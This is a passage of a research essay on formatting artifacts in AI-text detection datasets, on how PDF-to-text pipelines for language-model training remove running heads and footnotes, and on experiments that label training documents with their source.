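
In the SemEval set, labeling every abstract that contains a double space as human is correct 99 percent of the time. The generated abstracts contain line breaks, but their median line is about 480 characters, or several sentences, so most of those breaks are probably between paragraphs.

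Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2023) introduced the first of these sets in *M4*. In the same paper, they tested four people, who were right 72 percent of the time when telling human arXiv abstracts from ChatGPT's. Anyone who knew about the double spaces and could see them should have done far better.

Two details of M4 make the counts slightly less reliable. Its 15,000 human abstracts include only about 3,000 different ones, each stored once for every model that wrote a counterpart. Wang and colleagues mention, under data cleaning, that multiple line breaks in machine text could help detectors, but they don't specify what they removed. If they deleted some line breaks, the models' original output had more than the files do. The deleted breaks would mostly have been blank lines between paragraphs, so the contrast with 76-character lines should hold.

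### Where the line breaks came from

In their abstract, Voznyuk and Grabovoy call the line breaks a PDF extraction artifact. Later in the paper, they say instead that whoever collected the human abstracts kept the source's line wrapping, and that the median line length of 76 characters suggests an old 80-column limit.

The later explanation is much more likely. M4's human abstracts come from a collection of arXiv records on the data-sharing site Kaggle, and authors type those abstracts into a web form when they submit a paper. According to arXiv's help page *Title and Abstract Fields*, the server strips most of the author's own line breaks and wraps the abstract to 80 characters for its email announcements. The stored records are wrapped similarly. For example, the first three lines in the record of a 2007 paper on graph decompositions have 78, 74 and 79 characters. Lines extracted from PDFs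 would vary in length with the width of each paper's columns, and some would end in half a word, like "unim-".

The double spaces probably come from the same records. Not every author types two spaces after a full stop, so a rate of 100 percent suggests software added them. The 2007 record begins with two spaces and ends with a line break. If the other records do too, every abstract copied unchanged contains a double space. Trimming whitespace from the start and end of each abstract would remove most of the double spaces and leave the line breaks in the middle, which is roughly the pattern in the COLING set.

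Two of the four formatting features, curly quotation marks and long dashes, can only be evidence that an abstract here is machine-generated. According to the help page, the form rejects both, so an abstract that contains either is unlikely to be an unaltered arXiv record.

The line breaks still count as debris because they belong to the digital copy. But they come from the layout of an email, so they are weak evidence of how models treat scanned or converted pages.

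Dataset builders can also leave marks in the machine-written text. *CrisisFake* (2026), a study of posts about disasters, reports a retweet marker in 10.8 percent of AI-written posts and in none of the human ones, left behind when a cleaning step removed the user names that followed it. In a survey, *Are AI Detectors Good Enough?* (2024), Voznyuk, Grabovoy and two colleagues found that every detection dataset they analysed failed at least one of their quality checks.

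### Re-wrapping generated abstracts

To test whether detectors use the layout differences between human and machine-written abstracts, Voznyuk and Grabovoy gave the machine-written ones a human layout without changing a word. Their software removed the existing layout, then broke the lines at lengths drawn from the human abstracts in the same dataset. It also added double spaces between sentences as often as they appear in the human abstracts, and matched the human use of curly quotation marks and dashes. A final check confirmed that the letters and digits had not changed.

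An invented abstract that a model wrote as one long line might come out like this:

```
We examine the court rolls of three northern harbours and find that clerks
rarely separated foreign merchants from local ones.  The distinction became
important only after the wool trade moved north.
```

Any change of layout might affect a detector's output, so the researchers also gave every abstract a placebo edit. They followed the same procedure but used a layout measured from machine abstracts, which would put the example back on one long line. They then subtracted the placebo's effect from the effect of the human layout.

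They report both how far the score shifts beyond the placebo's effect and whether the detector's decision reverses. Suppose a detector gives the invented abstract a machine score of 0.65 and labels anything from 0.5 upwards as machine-written. The human layout lowers the score to 0.40, and the placebo lowers it to 0.63. The score shift beyond the placebo is 0.25 − 0.02 = 0.23, and the decision reverses because 0.40 is below 0.5. An abstract that starts at 0.95 could shift just as far and still be labelled machine-written.

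The study applied the test to three public detectors, none of them trained on these sets. The first learned from ChatGPT's and people's answers in a collection called HC3, and the second from the output of GPT-2. The third, RADAR, trained against a model that paraphrased text to fool it. The table gives the range over the three arXiv sets:

| Detector | Correct decisions reversed, beyond placebo | Mean score shift, beyond placebo |
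|---|---|---|
| HC3 detector | 42 to 58% | 0.20 to 0.27 |
| GPT-2 detector | 23 to 35% | 0.12 to 0.14 |
| RADAR | 5 to 18% | −0.02 to 0.01 |

The paper's abstract mixes up the two columns. It gives 20 to 27 percent as the share of correct decisions reversed, but the results section shows that these numbers are the HC3 detector's score shifts.

The share of reversals covers only the machine abstracts that the detector had already recognized, so it sounds larger than it is. In the M4 set, the HC3 detector recognized 183 of 500 machine abstracts. The human layout reversed about 106 more of those decisions than the placebo did, or 21 percent of all 500. Voznyuk and Grabovoy treat the score shift as their main result because it averages over all 500 and needs no threshold. RADAR's figures support that choice, since some of its decisions reversed although its average score barely moved.

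*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark, found the same weakness in the HC3 detector. Inserting paragraph breaks at half of the sentence boundaries in eight kinds of machine text, from recipes to abstracts, reduced the share that the detector caught from 44.8 to 5.2 percent. The share caught by GPTZero, a commercial detector, hardly changed, from 66.5 to 66.2 percent, so only some detectors rely on line breaks.

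#### The set where the pattern is reversed

The pattern is reversed in IDMGSP, a dataset built from whole papers, where 24 percent of the machine-generated introductions contain line breaks and none of the human ones do. If the HC3 detector treats line breaks as a human trait, giving a text the machine layout in this dataset should make it misclassify the text more often.

The machine layout reversed 41.8 percent of the detector's correct decisions, while the human layout reversed only 7.9 percent. The mean score shift was −0.17 (95 percent confidence interval −0.21 to −0.14). This rules out the objection that the test only picks out fragile decisions, because fragility alone would not change the direction of the effect. On the CHEAT dataset, where human and machine layouts hardly differ, the shift was about zero.

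The detectors also treated line breaks as evidence of a human author without treating their absence as evidence of a machine. Giving correctly recognized human texts a machine layout reversed at most 2 percent of decisions.

### Training detectors on normalized text

Voznyuk and Grabovoy also trained their own detectors from two existing language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. RoBERTa's tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, preserves line breaks and double spaces, while DeBERTa's discards both.

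RoBERTa detectors trained on arXiv abstracts scored a macro-F1 of 0.995 to 0.997 on new abstracts from the same set, compared with 0.687 to 0.773 for DeBERTa. But the RoBERTa detectors relied almost entirely on line breaks. On the four sets without a formatting difference, they gave every text the same label and scored 0.333.

When the researchers normalized the text before training, the average on those four sets rose from 0.333 to 0.652. The gain over all ten sets was much smaller:

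| RoBERTa, average over ten sets | Raw text | Normalized text |
|---|---|---|
| Tested on the set it trained on | 0.981 | 0.907 |
| Tested on other sets | 0.662 | 0.692 |
| Gap | 0.320 | 0.216 |

The gap shrank by a third, but about 70 percent of that came from lower scores on the familiar set rather than higher scores elsewhere. The lower scores are arguably a better measure of the detector, because it can no longer get the answer from the line breaks.

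The words of these abstracts may still be informative despite DeBERTa's low scores. In M4's own tests, a detector built on XLM-R, whose tokenizer also discards line breaks, identified ChatGPT's arXiv abstracts without error. That detector had to recognize only one model, whereas the M4 set that Voznyuk and Grabovoy used contains output from five. They acknowledge that a larger or better-tuned DeBERTa might have done better.

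### Assistants can still wrap lines

Assistants leave out the line breaks even though they can produce them. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's assistant Claude 3.5 Haiku prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, it predicted the breaks in the right places at every width.

To do this, the model keeps a running count of the characters in the current line, although its input consists of tokens. It compares that count with the length of earlier lines to estimate how much room is left, and predicts a break if the next word won't fit. When the researchers altered the internal count, the predicted break changed too. They trace this ability to training text with fixed line widths, such as email archives and scanned articles.

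An assistant can therefore retain what it learned about page layout and still write an abstract as one unbroken paragraph. One likely reason is that a request for an abstract contains no wrapped lines to continue, whereas Gurnee and colleagues' texts did. Post-training may also discourage line breaks. The detector study can't separate these explanations because it doesn't compare base models with assistants, and the models that wrote M4's abstracts had all learned to follow instructions.

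*RAID* includes abstracts by both the base and chat versions of Mistral 7B and MPT 30B, so researchers could count the line breaks in each. But the base models received a lead-in to the full text of an abstract "from arxiv.org", while the chat models received an instruction to write one. A base model that had learned arXiv's records might wrap its lines because of that phrase alone. A cleaner test would give both versions the same two wrapped lines of an abstract to continue.

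The counts may also be out of date, because the models named for the arXiv sets all date from 2024 or earlier and later models can write quite differently. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 model versions rewrite abstracts from a scientific journal. A detector trained on GPT-4's rewrites caught at most 0.6 percent of the rewrites by any OpenAI model from GPT-5 onward. Detection generally failed where vocabulary had changed most, so the result is not direct evidence about layout, but it is a reason to repeat the line-break counts on current models.

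These abstracts provide almost no evidence about stamps, running heads and page numbers. The study measured only whitespace and surface features such as punctuation, and the human abstracts came from records that never had pages. Even a model that imitated print perfectly would rarely produce a running head in a 200-word abstract. A proper test would compare generated articles several pages long with human articles extracted from PDFs.

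## How current training pipelines strip page marks

Unlike the human-written abstracts in the detector study, whole articles have pages, but the software that now converts them for training removes most running heads and page numbers before a language model can learn them. The cleaning rules for Harvard's books could use only the text. Newer converters use an image of the page, where position and type size distinguish a running head from the body text.

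### Two large collections of PDFs

The Allen Institute for AI built olmOCR, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters that converts page images to text. Poznanski and colleagues list automatic removal of headers and footers among its features and report a cost of under $200 per million pages. The institute used olmOCR to prepare text for its own language models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a crawl of 238 million PDFs that replaced peS2o, the institute's earlier source of academic papers.

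When olmOCR fails on a page, the pipeline falls back on pdftotext, one of the tools that mix running heads with body text. The pipeline discards any document that needs this fallback on more than one page in 250, so a single failure excludes any document shorter than 250 pages, such as a 20-page article. The conversion produced 160 million documents, and later filtering left 108 million. Any running heads in the journal articles among them must be ones that olmOCR itself failed to remove.

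Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) describes a larger collection of 475 million documents and about 3 trillion tokens. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, took the files from Common Crawl. Running a vision-language model on all of them would have taken too much computing power, so the company trained a small classifier to sort them. Files with usable embedded text go to Docling, an open-source converter that runs on ordinary processors. Scans go to RolmOCR, a vision-language model from the company Reducto, as does every file that Common Crawl had cut short.

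The classifier looks at eight random pages of each file. On held-out files, it scored an F1 of 0.71 for recognizing those that need OCR, so it misroutes a fair number. A scanned journal article with a hidden OCR layer is an awkward case because its text is easy to extract but may be full of old OCR errors. If the invented article on the harbour court went to Docling, "derks" would stay in the text. RolmOCR would read the image again and probably write "clerks".

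Other developers reuse these tools and collections. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports training on the Italian part of FinePDFs. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes tens of millions of PDFs, including works in the humanities and social sciences. Its developers converted them with two other programs, MinerU and DeepSeek-OCR, then applied rules to repair "repetition or extraction noise". That description is too general to show what happened to running heads.

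### How a layout model finds a running head

Docling uses a layout model called Heron, which draws boxes around the parts of a page and labels them. Livathinos, Auer and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Layout Analysis Models for Docling*, describe the process:

1. The model looks at an image of the page and proposes boxes, each with a label and a confidence score.
2. Docling drops every box whose score is below the minimum for its label.
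3. It matches each remaining box to the pieces of text in the PDF that overlap it best, and adjusts the box to fit them exactly.
4. Where several boxes still overlap, it keeps one, chosen by rules that consider the label, the size and the score.

The 17 labels include "page-header", "page-footer" and "footnote". None is for page numbers, so "THE HARBOUR COURT 213" would be a single page header. The training data contained 113,191 page headers and 130,386 page footers, but only 12,186 footnotes. Docling's documentation classes headers and footers as "furniture", separate from the main body, so a user can leave them out without searching for particular words.

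This method can remove a running head that appears only once, which a rule based on repetition cannot do. It can also recognize a two-letter head or a page number in Roman numerals if the model has learned what these look like on a page.

Older detectors did poorly on footers. The *Docling Technical Report* (2024) reproduces a table in which human annotators scored 93 to 94 for agreement on page footers, while four detectors scored only 59 to 62. That sounds as if the detectors missed many footers, but the score also depends on how precisely they place the boxes. It uses the ratio

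overlap = area that two boxes share / area that they cover together

and averages the results for required overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95. Thin boxes suffer most. In a sample page from *Structured Layout Priors for Robust Out-of-Distribution Visual Document Understanding* (2026), which tests a related model, the footer is 7 units high and one paragraph is 22. If a detector put both boxes 2 units too low, the paragraph's overlap would be 20/24, or 0.83, and the footer's only 5/9, or 0.56. The footer would fail most of the thresholds, although fitting the box to the text in step 3 might still correct it.

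The share of footers a detector misses is a better guide to what stays in the text. *A document processing pipeline for the construction of a dataset* (2025) reports results for a different layout model, trained on judgments of the Italian Supreme Court. The model found 92.6 percent of the 67 footers in the test, so it missed about five. Of the boxes it labelled as footers, 95.4 percent were correct. Court judgments have a fairly uniform layout, so footers in a mixed collection of journals could be harder to detect.

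FinePDFs adds a second filter after conversion. It compares the top and bottom lines across pages, ignores differences in digits, and deletes the longest repeated pattern that occurs on enough pages. Another rule deletes page numbers. Hugging Face trained small language models on text with and without the repeated lines and reports that removing them worked well.

The two filters may work less well together than expected, because a better layout model makes more isolated mistakes, which are harder for the repetition rule to catch. If Docling leaves out 18 of the 20 download notices in a JSTOR article, the remaining two are on only a tenth of the pages. That may be too few for the repetition rule, which would easily have caught all 20 if Docling had left them in.

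### Teaching a model to leave text out

A vision-language model such as olmOCR generates a page's text one token at a time without first labeling its regions, so it has to learn to omit running heads that appear in the page image.

OCR models learn to omit page marks mostly by imitating other models' transcriptions. Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo (*olmOCR 2*, 2025) trained the second version of olmOCR on 267,962 pages transcribed by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The first version learned from transcriptions by GPT-4o, which deliberately left out extraneous text in headers and footers, according to *Finetuning olmOCR to be a faithful OCR-Engine*. Reducto's RolmOCR learned to omit the same text. According to its model card, *RolmOCR*, the company used olmOCR's training set and changed only the rotation of about 15 percent of the pages.

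The second version of olmOCR was then trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for passing automatic tests. For each test, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was given a real page and wrote a web page that resembled it, with the running head and foot inside special tags. Software turned the web page into an image for olmOCR to transcribe, then used the tags to check that the transcription left out the head and foot. Claude's mistakes in copying the original page did not make the tests wrong, because the image and the tests both came from Claude's version.

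During training, olmOCR generated 28 transcriptions of each page, and each received a reward equal to the share of tests it passed. Training then made the higher-scoring transcriptions of each page more likely. With 30,381 tests for 2,186 pages, the average page had about 14, so printing one forbidden running head typically lowered the reward by about 0.07.

Before this stage, olmOCR had learned most of how to handle running heads by imitation. This stage raised its score for leaving out headers and footers from 93.7 to 96.1 percent, and its score on tables from 77.9 to 84.9 percent. These gains also include the effect of averaging six trained models.

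*LightOnOCR* (2026), another converter, builds on the same method but reverses the reward to favor the presence of headers, footers and page numbers, because it is meant to copy everything visible on the page. Two models can therefore receive opposite training on whether to print the same running head.

Keeping these marks has practical benefits. When the faithful version's developers tried the original olmOCR on invoices, it consistently left out important information in the headers and footers. A journal's running head may be the only place on a page that names the article.

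Some systems keep the marks but separate them from the prose. Granite-Docling, the model in *Structured Layout Priors for Robust Out-of-Distribution Visual Document Understanding*, has special tags for page headers, page footers and page breaks. Microsoft's *Markdown elements* describes a converter that puts headers, footers and page numbers in comments, which don't appear in the formatted document. A training pipeline would still have to delete these comments, because a language model trains on the underlying text, comments included.

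### What the benchmark measures

The standard test is olmOCR-Bench, which has about 7,000 pass-or-fail checks on 1,400 documents. Its 753 checks for headers and footers each pass if a particular phrase is absent from the output. The table combines results from Poznanski and colleagues with more recent ones from IDP Leaderboard's *OlmOCR Bench* and Codesota's *olmOCR-Bench*. Some scores come from the systems' own developers.

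| System | Headers and footers | Old scans | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR-VL | 97.0% | 37.8% | 80.0% |
| Nanonets OCR-3 | 96.6% | 49.6% | 87.4% |
| MinerU 2.5.4 | 96.6% | 33.7% | 75.2% |
| olmOCR 2 | 96.1% | 47.7% | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 96.1% | 33.3% | 75.7% |
| Chandra OCR 2 | 92.5% | 49.8% | 85.9% |
| Datalab Marker | 88.6% | 51.9% | 83.2% |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 32.1% | 40.9% | 69.5% |

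The top five are too close to rank, because a score of 96.1 percent on 753 checks has a margin of error of about 1.4 points. Nanonets-OCR2-3B did well on tables and small print, so its low score probably reflects a decision to transcribe headers.

At olmOCR 2's failure rate, a twenty-page article with a running head and a page number on every page would keep one or two of its 40 marks. This estimate is rough because the test pages are not a random sample of journals, but it suggests that a large cleaned collection contains many thinly scattered running heads.

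The header and footer checks only test whether certain text is absent, so a converter could pass all of them by returning a blank page. Other parts of the benchmark would catch a blank page, but a converter that regularly dropped the last line of an article along with the page number could still get full marks for headers and footers.

Old scans are the most common source of failure. Even the best system in the table passes only about half of the checks on old scans, while several systems pass nearly 90 percent on modern mathematical papers. These errors don't necessarily involve running heads, but many journals in digital libraries are old scans.

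### Footnotes still interrupt the sentence

Pipelines treat footnotes differently because the author wrote them. Docling labels them separately from page footers and doesn't class them as furniture. The absence checks in olmOCR-Bench cover headers, footers and page numbers, so deleting a footnote would not help olmOCR pass them.

A note that stays in the text also tends to stay in its old place. Converters such as olmOCR transcribe one page at a time, which puts the footnote after the last line of the page, even when that line ends in mid-sentence. The invented article might now come out like this:

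```
The harbour court kept no separate roll for foreign merchants,3 and
its clerks seem to have thought the distinction unim-
3. The earliest surviving roll dates from 1391.
portant until the wool trade moved north.
```

The download notice, running head and page number are gone, and "clerks" is correct. But the word broken across the pages is still split, because each image given to the converter contained only half of it. The converter might instead complete the first half as "unimportant", which would leave a stray "portant" at the start of the next page.

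Converted copies of recent papers have footnotes in the middle of sentences. In one copy of the paper by Livathinos and colleagues, the web address of Docling's code comes between "a total of" and "2.3M document layout elements". In a copy of the second olmOCR paper, two footnotes separate "the same" from "document image". The page numbers are missing from both copies, but the notes remain. A copy of the newspaper study by Cargnelutti and colleagues has a lone 7, probably the page number, followed by footnote 7, between "at the level of a full" and "word or sentence".

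A pipeline that labels notes separately could move each one to the end of the article, or at least to the end of the paragraph. That would repair the interrupted sentence without losing the author's words. This is harder with plain text from a vision-language model, where only the note's number and odd position identify it.

Labelling errors can also delete notes. If a layout model mistakes a short footnote for a page footer, the pipeline removes the note along with the page marks, and the "3" in "merchants,3" no longer refers to anything. FinePDFs' second filter may also delete repeated citations, for the same reason that Harvard's rule deleted references to the war archive.

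### Invented and missing text

A vision-language model can produce a whole page of fluent text that was never in the scan, whereas conventional OCR software usually gets individual letters wrong. Hugging Face found such invented text on about 0.1 percent of the pages that RolmOCR processed, mostly blank pages and pages of pictures. RolmOCR turned one scan that had only some decorative handwriting into three paragraphs about an "intricate web of relationships" in society, with a conclusion about building sustainable communities.

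The invented passages all began with "The" in the same distinctive way, so Hugging Face could search for that opening and have another vision-language model check the suspicious pages. This kept the cost down, but it would miss any invented text that began differently. The 0.1 percent figure therefore counts only invented text that fits this pattern.

Poznanski and colleagues traced the same fault in olmOCR to a bug that skipped every blank page during training, so the model never learned that the correct output could be empty. RolmOCR's training may have had the same bug if it reused olmOCR's code as well as its data, though the model card doesn't mention it. When the olmOCR team fixed the bug and retrained the model, its overall benchmark score stayed at 78.5 percent, which shows that a benchmark score can fail to reflect an error that adds whole paragraphs to a training corpus.

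RolmOCR also sometimes repeated itself until it ran out of space. A check that stopped these loops raised its speed from 4.1 to 5.17 pages per second, so the loops had evidently taken up about a fifth of the computing time. To deal with such loops, olmOCR starts with very little randomness in its choice of tokens, because that gives more accurate text, and retries with more only if the transcription fails to end.

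Smaller additions are harder to classify as errors. Cargnelutti and colleagues show a damaged newspaper advertisement with letters missing from the word "Storage". The conventional program Tesseract returned "Ste age Revs s may he found", while a vision-language model restored "Storage-Rooms may be found". The restoration is almost certainly right, but the same kind of guess put modern facts into the old books that talkie's developers converted.

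These systems also leave out text that they should keep. Reducto's *Introducing RolmOCR* gives an example in which RolmOCR omits a subtitle from a table in an academic paper, while olmOCR includes it. olmOCR receives information stored in the PDF as well as the page image, whereas RolmOCR receives only the image, to save time and memory.

Whole pages can also go missing. Hugging Face discards pages on which RolmOCR fails, runs out of space or repeats itself, and warns that some documents are therefore incomplete. If page 213 of an article is discarded, the text runs directly from page 212 to page 214, and a language model trains on the start of one sentence joined to the end of another. The pipeline also deletes the page numbers, which would have shown the gap.

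The text-based route has more familiar faults. Docling can break words, put paragraphs in the wrong order and lose tables. The text extracted from pictures included tick labels and stray letters from charts, much like the remains of the musical score in Pace's article, so Hugging Face discards text from a picture unless more than 80 percent of its characters are letters.

Hugging Face also had a language model grade the quality of extraction from 0 to 3, then trained a smaller model to do the same. Keeping only documents that scored at least 2.5 would have removed 64 percent of the collection. Small language models trained on what remained did about as well as those trained on everything. The grading instructions covered garbled characters, broken lines and stray spaces but not running heads, so this test does not measure the harm running heads do. The filter also removed many documents that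 were merely untidy, and losing them may have cancelled the benefit of cleaner text.

### What a clean output can mean

A language model may write ten pages of scholarly prose without a running head because it trained on cleaned text, or because it trained on many running heads and learned not to print them. Readers can't tell which from the pages alone.

Converters can recognize page marks without reproducing them. To leave out "THE HARBOUR COURT 213" and keep the sentences around it, olmOCR has to distinguish the running head from the prose, which it learned to do in training. It is less clear whether an ordinary language model that produces clean text has learned this distinction, since a model trained only on cleaned text could write the same page without learning what a running head is.

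However, a large model has probably learned something about page marks, because converters miss some of them and PDFs are only part of the training text. Hugging Face recommends keeping PDF data below 25 percent of the mixture, and the web pages that make up much of the rest can contain text that people copied from older scans. It is more likely that running heads appeared too rarely in training for the model to learn them well, or that the model learned them and post-training then made them unlikely in an answer.

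Olmo 3 offers a way to compare these explanations, because its converted PDFs are public, as Freeburg's survey of training corpora shows. Researchers could count the surviving running heads and then give the base model an article that still has its heads. If the model learned to expect the next one only after several pages, it would probably be relying on the prompt. A strong expectation after the first head would suggest that it had learned the pattern in training. Repeating the test after post-training would show whether the expectation had weakened or the model had merely stopped printing heads in its answers. (Converters also add heading marks to the text, so the test would have to keep those constant.)

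When a company doesn't publish its training text, outsiders cannot count the page marks that survived, so a mark in the output is more informative than its absence. FinePDFs' treatment of personal information could make one kind of mark traceable. The pipeline replaces every public IP address with one of six fixed addresses. The IP address in any JSTOR notice that survived the other filters would therefore be one of those six, and predicting it would take a language model only about 2.6 bits of information instead of up to 32.

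If a model prints "This content downloaded from" followed by one of the replacement IP addresses, the text almost certainly passed through Hugging Face's software. The address alone would not identify FinePDFs as the source, because the company's earlier web collections used the same replacement step. But it would rule out the possibility that the model learned the notice only from unaltered JSTOR files.

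## Training experiments that label each document with its source

A model might learn only to predict the running heads and download notices that remain after cleaning. It could also use them to predict the surrounding text, for example by giving footnotes a higher probability after a journal's name. No published experiment seems to have tested this with scholarly page marks. The closest experiments add a web address or another source label to each training document, then compare the resulting model with one trained without labels.

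Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, give a formula that shows why a label could matter. Without one, a model has to average over all the sources the text might come from:

p(next token | text) = Σ p(next token | text, source) × p(source | text)

Source labels are most useful early in a document, before the text itself makes the source clear. Suppose that after the opening of the invented article on the harbour court, a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to a history journal and 0.4 to a historical novel. If a note number comes next 3 percent of the time in journals and never in novels, the model gives it a probability of 1.8 percent. A running head that identifies the source as a journal raises this to 3 percent, which saves log₂(3/1.8) = 0.74 bits when a note number does appear. After a page of argument and footnotes, the model might already give the journal 0.99,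 and the same running head would save about 0.01 bits.

### Labels among junk text

In an early test reported in *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies. An eighth of the tokens came from useful biographies, each repeated 100 times. The rest came from junk biographies, drawn from a pool of 100 million people so large that most of them never appeared. They then measured how much information about the people in the useful biographies each model stored per parameter.

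Junk data reduced the amount of knowledge the model stored from useful biographies by a factor of up to 20. When every useful biography began with the same special token, the factor was only 2, although nothing in the training identified that token as a sign of quality. Junk that repeated the same 1,000 people caused no reduction.

Most of a download notice is the same in every file, so it is the harmless kind of junk. Only the address and time resemble the random biographies.

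Larger models may need less help from labels. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) describes adding unlabelled junk to a pool of 670 million tokens of web text. Random text did little damage to large models. Documents with shuffled words improved them after enough passes through the data, perhaps because large models can distinguish junk from ordinary text without labels.

### Web addresses as labels

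Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested labels on ordinary web pages. They put a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" above each document and left it out of the training loss. They removed the labels for the last 10 percent of training so that the model would also work without them.

With 1.6 billion parameters and 160 billion training tokens, the labelled model averaged 56.7 percent on ten tests, and the unlabelled model averaged 55.7 percent. The unlabelled model needed 240 billion tokens to match the labelled model's score. But labels did not improve average text prediction. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 13.3 with labels and 13.2 without. Each figure comes from a single training run.

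Adding a web address to the prompt also changed the model's score on a test of common sense. The model scored 60.9 percent with the address of a trivia site, 53.6 percent with that of the forum 4chan, and 54.7 percent with no address.

Labels can help in training even if they are meaningless. When the researchers replaced each address with a random string, the average stayed at 56.7, so grouping documents from the same site was apparently enough. Keeping only the ending of each address, such as "org", reduced the average to 56.2, probably because it grouped too many unrelated sites together.

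By this standard, a running head is a better label than a download notice. A journal's name groups articles much as a web domain groups pages, and an article's short title indicates its subject. JSTOR's notice groups articles from every field together, and its IP address identifies whoever downloaded the file.

### Conflicting results on which labels help

Later work has reproduced only part of this. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. Full web addresses raised the average score on nine tests from 46.7 to 47.8 percent when the prompt included five worked examples, but only from 46.7 to 46.9 percent without examples. Labels for quality or topic did not help, and adding a quality label to the address lowered the five-example score to 46.1. The recipe from Gao and colleagues scored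 46.7, the same as no labels, possibly because the data, model and tests were different.

*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) used the same setup to compare labels placed before the text with labels placed after it. The model trained without labels again scored 46.7.

| Label | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, detailed | 47.3 | 47.3 |
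| Topic and format, broad | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Quality, detailed score | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Quality, broad score | 46.6 | 47.1 |

A label placed after a document cannot help the model predict that document's text, because the model predicts each token only from the tokens before it. Such a label can help only if learning to predict it improves the model in other ways, so the researchers included these labels in the loss. In that position, the web address lost nearly all its benefit, but the detailed topic label did not. The researchers averaged three runs only for labels that beat the unlabelled model, so differences of a few tenths of a point could be due to chance.

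Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, separated the effect of labels in training from their effect in the prompt. They trained models on news articles with or without the web address, country and continent. The test questions had different answers in different countries, such as which agency publishes census figures. They counted how often a model's preference between two answers changed to match the country in the prompt:

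| Parameters | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion | 21.4% | 24.1% |

The larger model gained most of its ability from ordinary news text, and training on labels added less than three points. A model can therefore use a source line as evidence without training on consistent labels. Ordinary models plausibly use running heads too, at least when the head contains information that the preceding text does not.

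Some developers now label training texts with information about their source. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on an open model, describes putting each text's content type (such as "Book", "Paper" or "Web"), language, domain and source before the text itself. A running head adds less information when the text already has such a label.

### Labels can weaken a model's own inference

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) found in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* that training with labels can make a model worse at recognizing the source of unlabelled text. They generated strings of symbols from 32 artificial grammars, each defined by five choices between two sets of rules. Each label listed some or all of a grammar's five choices, and half the strings in the labelled training sets had a label.

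When tested without labels, all the models had about the same average prediction loss. But they differed greatly when they had to complete a string from a short beginning. The table gives the share of completed strings that were grammatical:

| Symbols in the prompt | Trained without labels | Three choices labelled | All five labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 88% | 74% |
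| 25 | 82% | 88% | 83% |
| 50 | 83% | 86% | 82% |

Because of the labels, these models evidently got less practice at working out the grammar from the first few symbols. Gao and colleagues found a similar dependence on labels in their web models. Without the final unlabelled stage of training, the average on tests without addresses fell to 50.3 percent, compared with 55.7 percent for a model never trained on labels.

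A model trained mostly on articles with running heads might likewise be slower to recognize scholarly prose without them. The effect is probably weaker than with the grammar labels, which came before all other text, because an article's first running head usually comes after hundreds of words of prose.

### Headings as cues to what follows

Freeburg studied headings, not source labels, but headings are short, free-standing lines and look more like running heads than a web address does. Deleting the headings made the prose that followed harder to predict for the five base models described earlier and for a sixth tested later.

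The benefit of a heading fades quickly. Freeburg deleted the chapter headings from *Moby-Dick* and measured how much harder the following prose became for a model with 1.7 billion parameters:

| Tokens after the heading | Extra loss per character | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 0.048 bits | 3.1 bits |
| 17 to 64 | 0.012 bits | 2.4 bits |
| 65 to 256 | 0.004 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 257 to 1,024 | 0.001 bits | 4.0 bits |

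Beyond that, the difference was too small to detect, so a heading in this book saves about 13 bits in all. (The totals assume four characters per token.) Some of that saving may come from the words in the titles. "The Whiteness of the Whale", for example, includes words that the chapter uses. The test on five models avoided this problem by deleting only bare labels such as "CHAPTER IV.", which limited it to twelve works.

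Freeburg attributes the result to the reliability of headings, arguing that a model that can depend on them gets less practice at inferring structure from the prose. The evidence for this explanation is thin, because the study measured finished models rather than training models with and without headings. Headings were also less reliable than Freeburg predicted. In narrative works, about 97 percent of the marks were at a real boundary, but in essays the figure was at most 77 percent, largely because software mistook one book's numbered endnotes for headings.

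The finding that models don't restore missing headings also has a weakness, because at least 84 percent of the continuations in every condition of the main test got stuck repeating themselves. Random sampling stopped the repetition, however, and still produced only one heading-like line in 62 continuations.

Running heads could make short lines less reliable as signs of a new section, because they look like headings but appear mid-sentence. Freeburg found heading-like marks in 92.5 percent of 267 library scans of books from before 1929, having expected few, and attributes them to remnants of the printed page. Freeburg proposes a training format that deletes both chapter headings and running heads, so an experiment with that format would not show which deletion mattered.

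### A stamp at the foot of the page

A label at the start of an article can inform everything after it, but only within the same training sequence. A download notice comes too late for the first page but returns on every later one. The table shows how much of a twenty-page article has the mark somewhere before it in the same sequence, if each page has 650 tokens of prose and a 35-token notice:

| Mark | Sequences of 2,049 tokens | Sequences of 8,192 tokens |
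|---|---|---|
| Label once, at the start of the article | 15% | 60% |
| Notice at the foot of every page | about 80% | about 93% |

This assumes that the article begins a sequence and that later sequences start at random points on a page. Running heads that begin on the second page reach nearly the same share as the notice. The researchers avoided the problem in the experiments on label position by attaching the label to every sequence of a long document.

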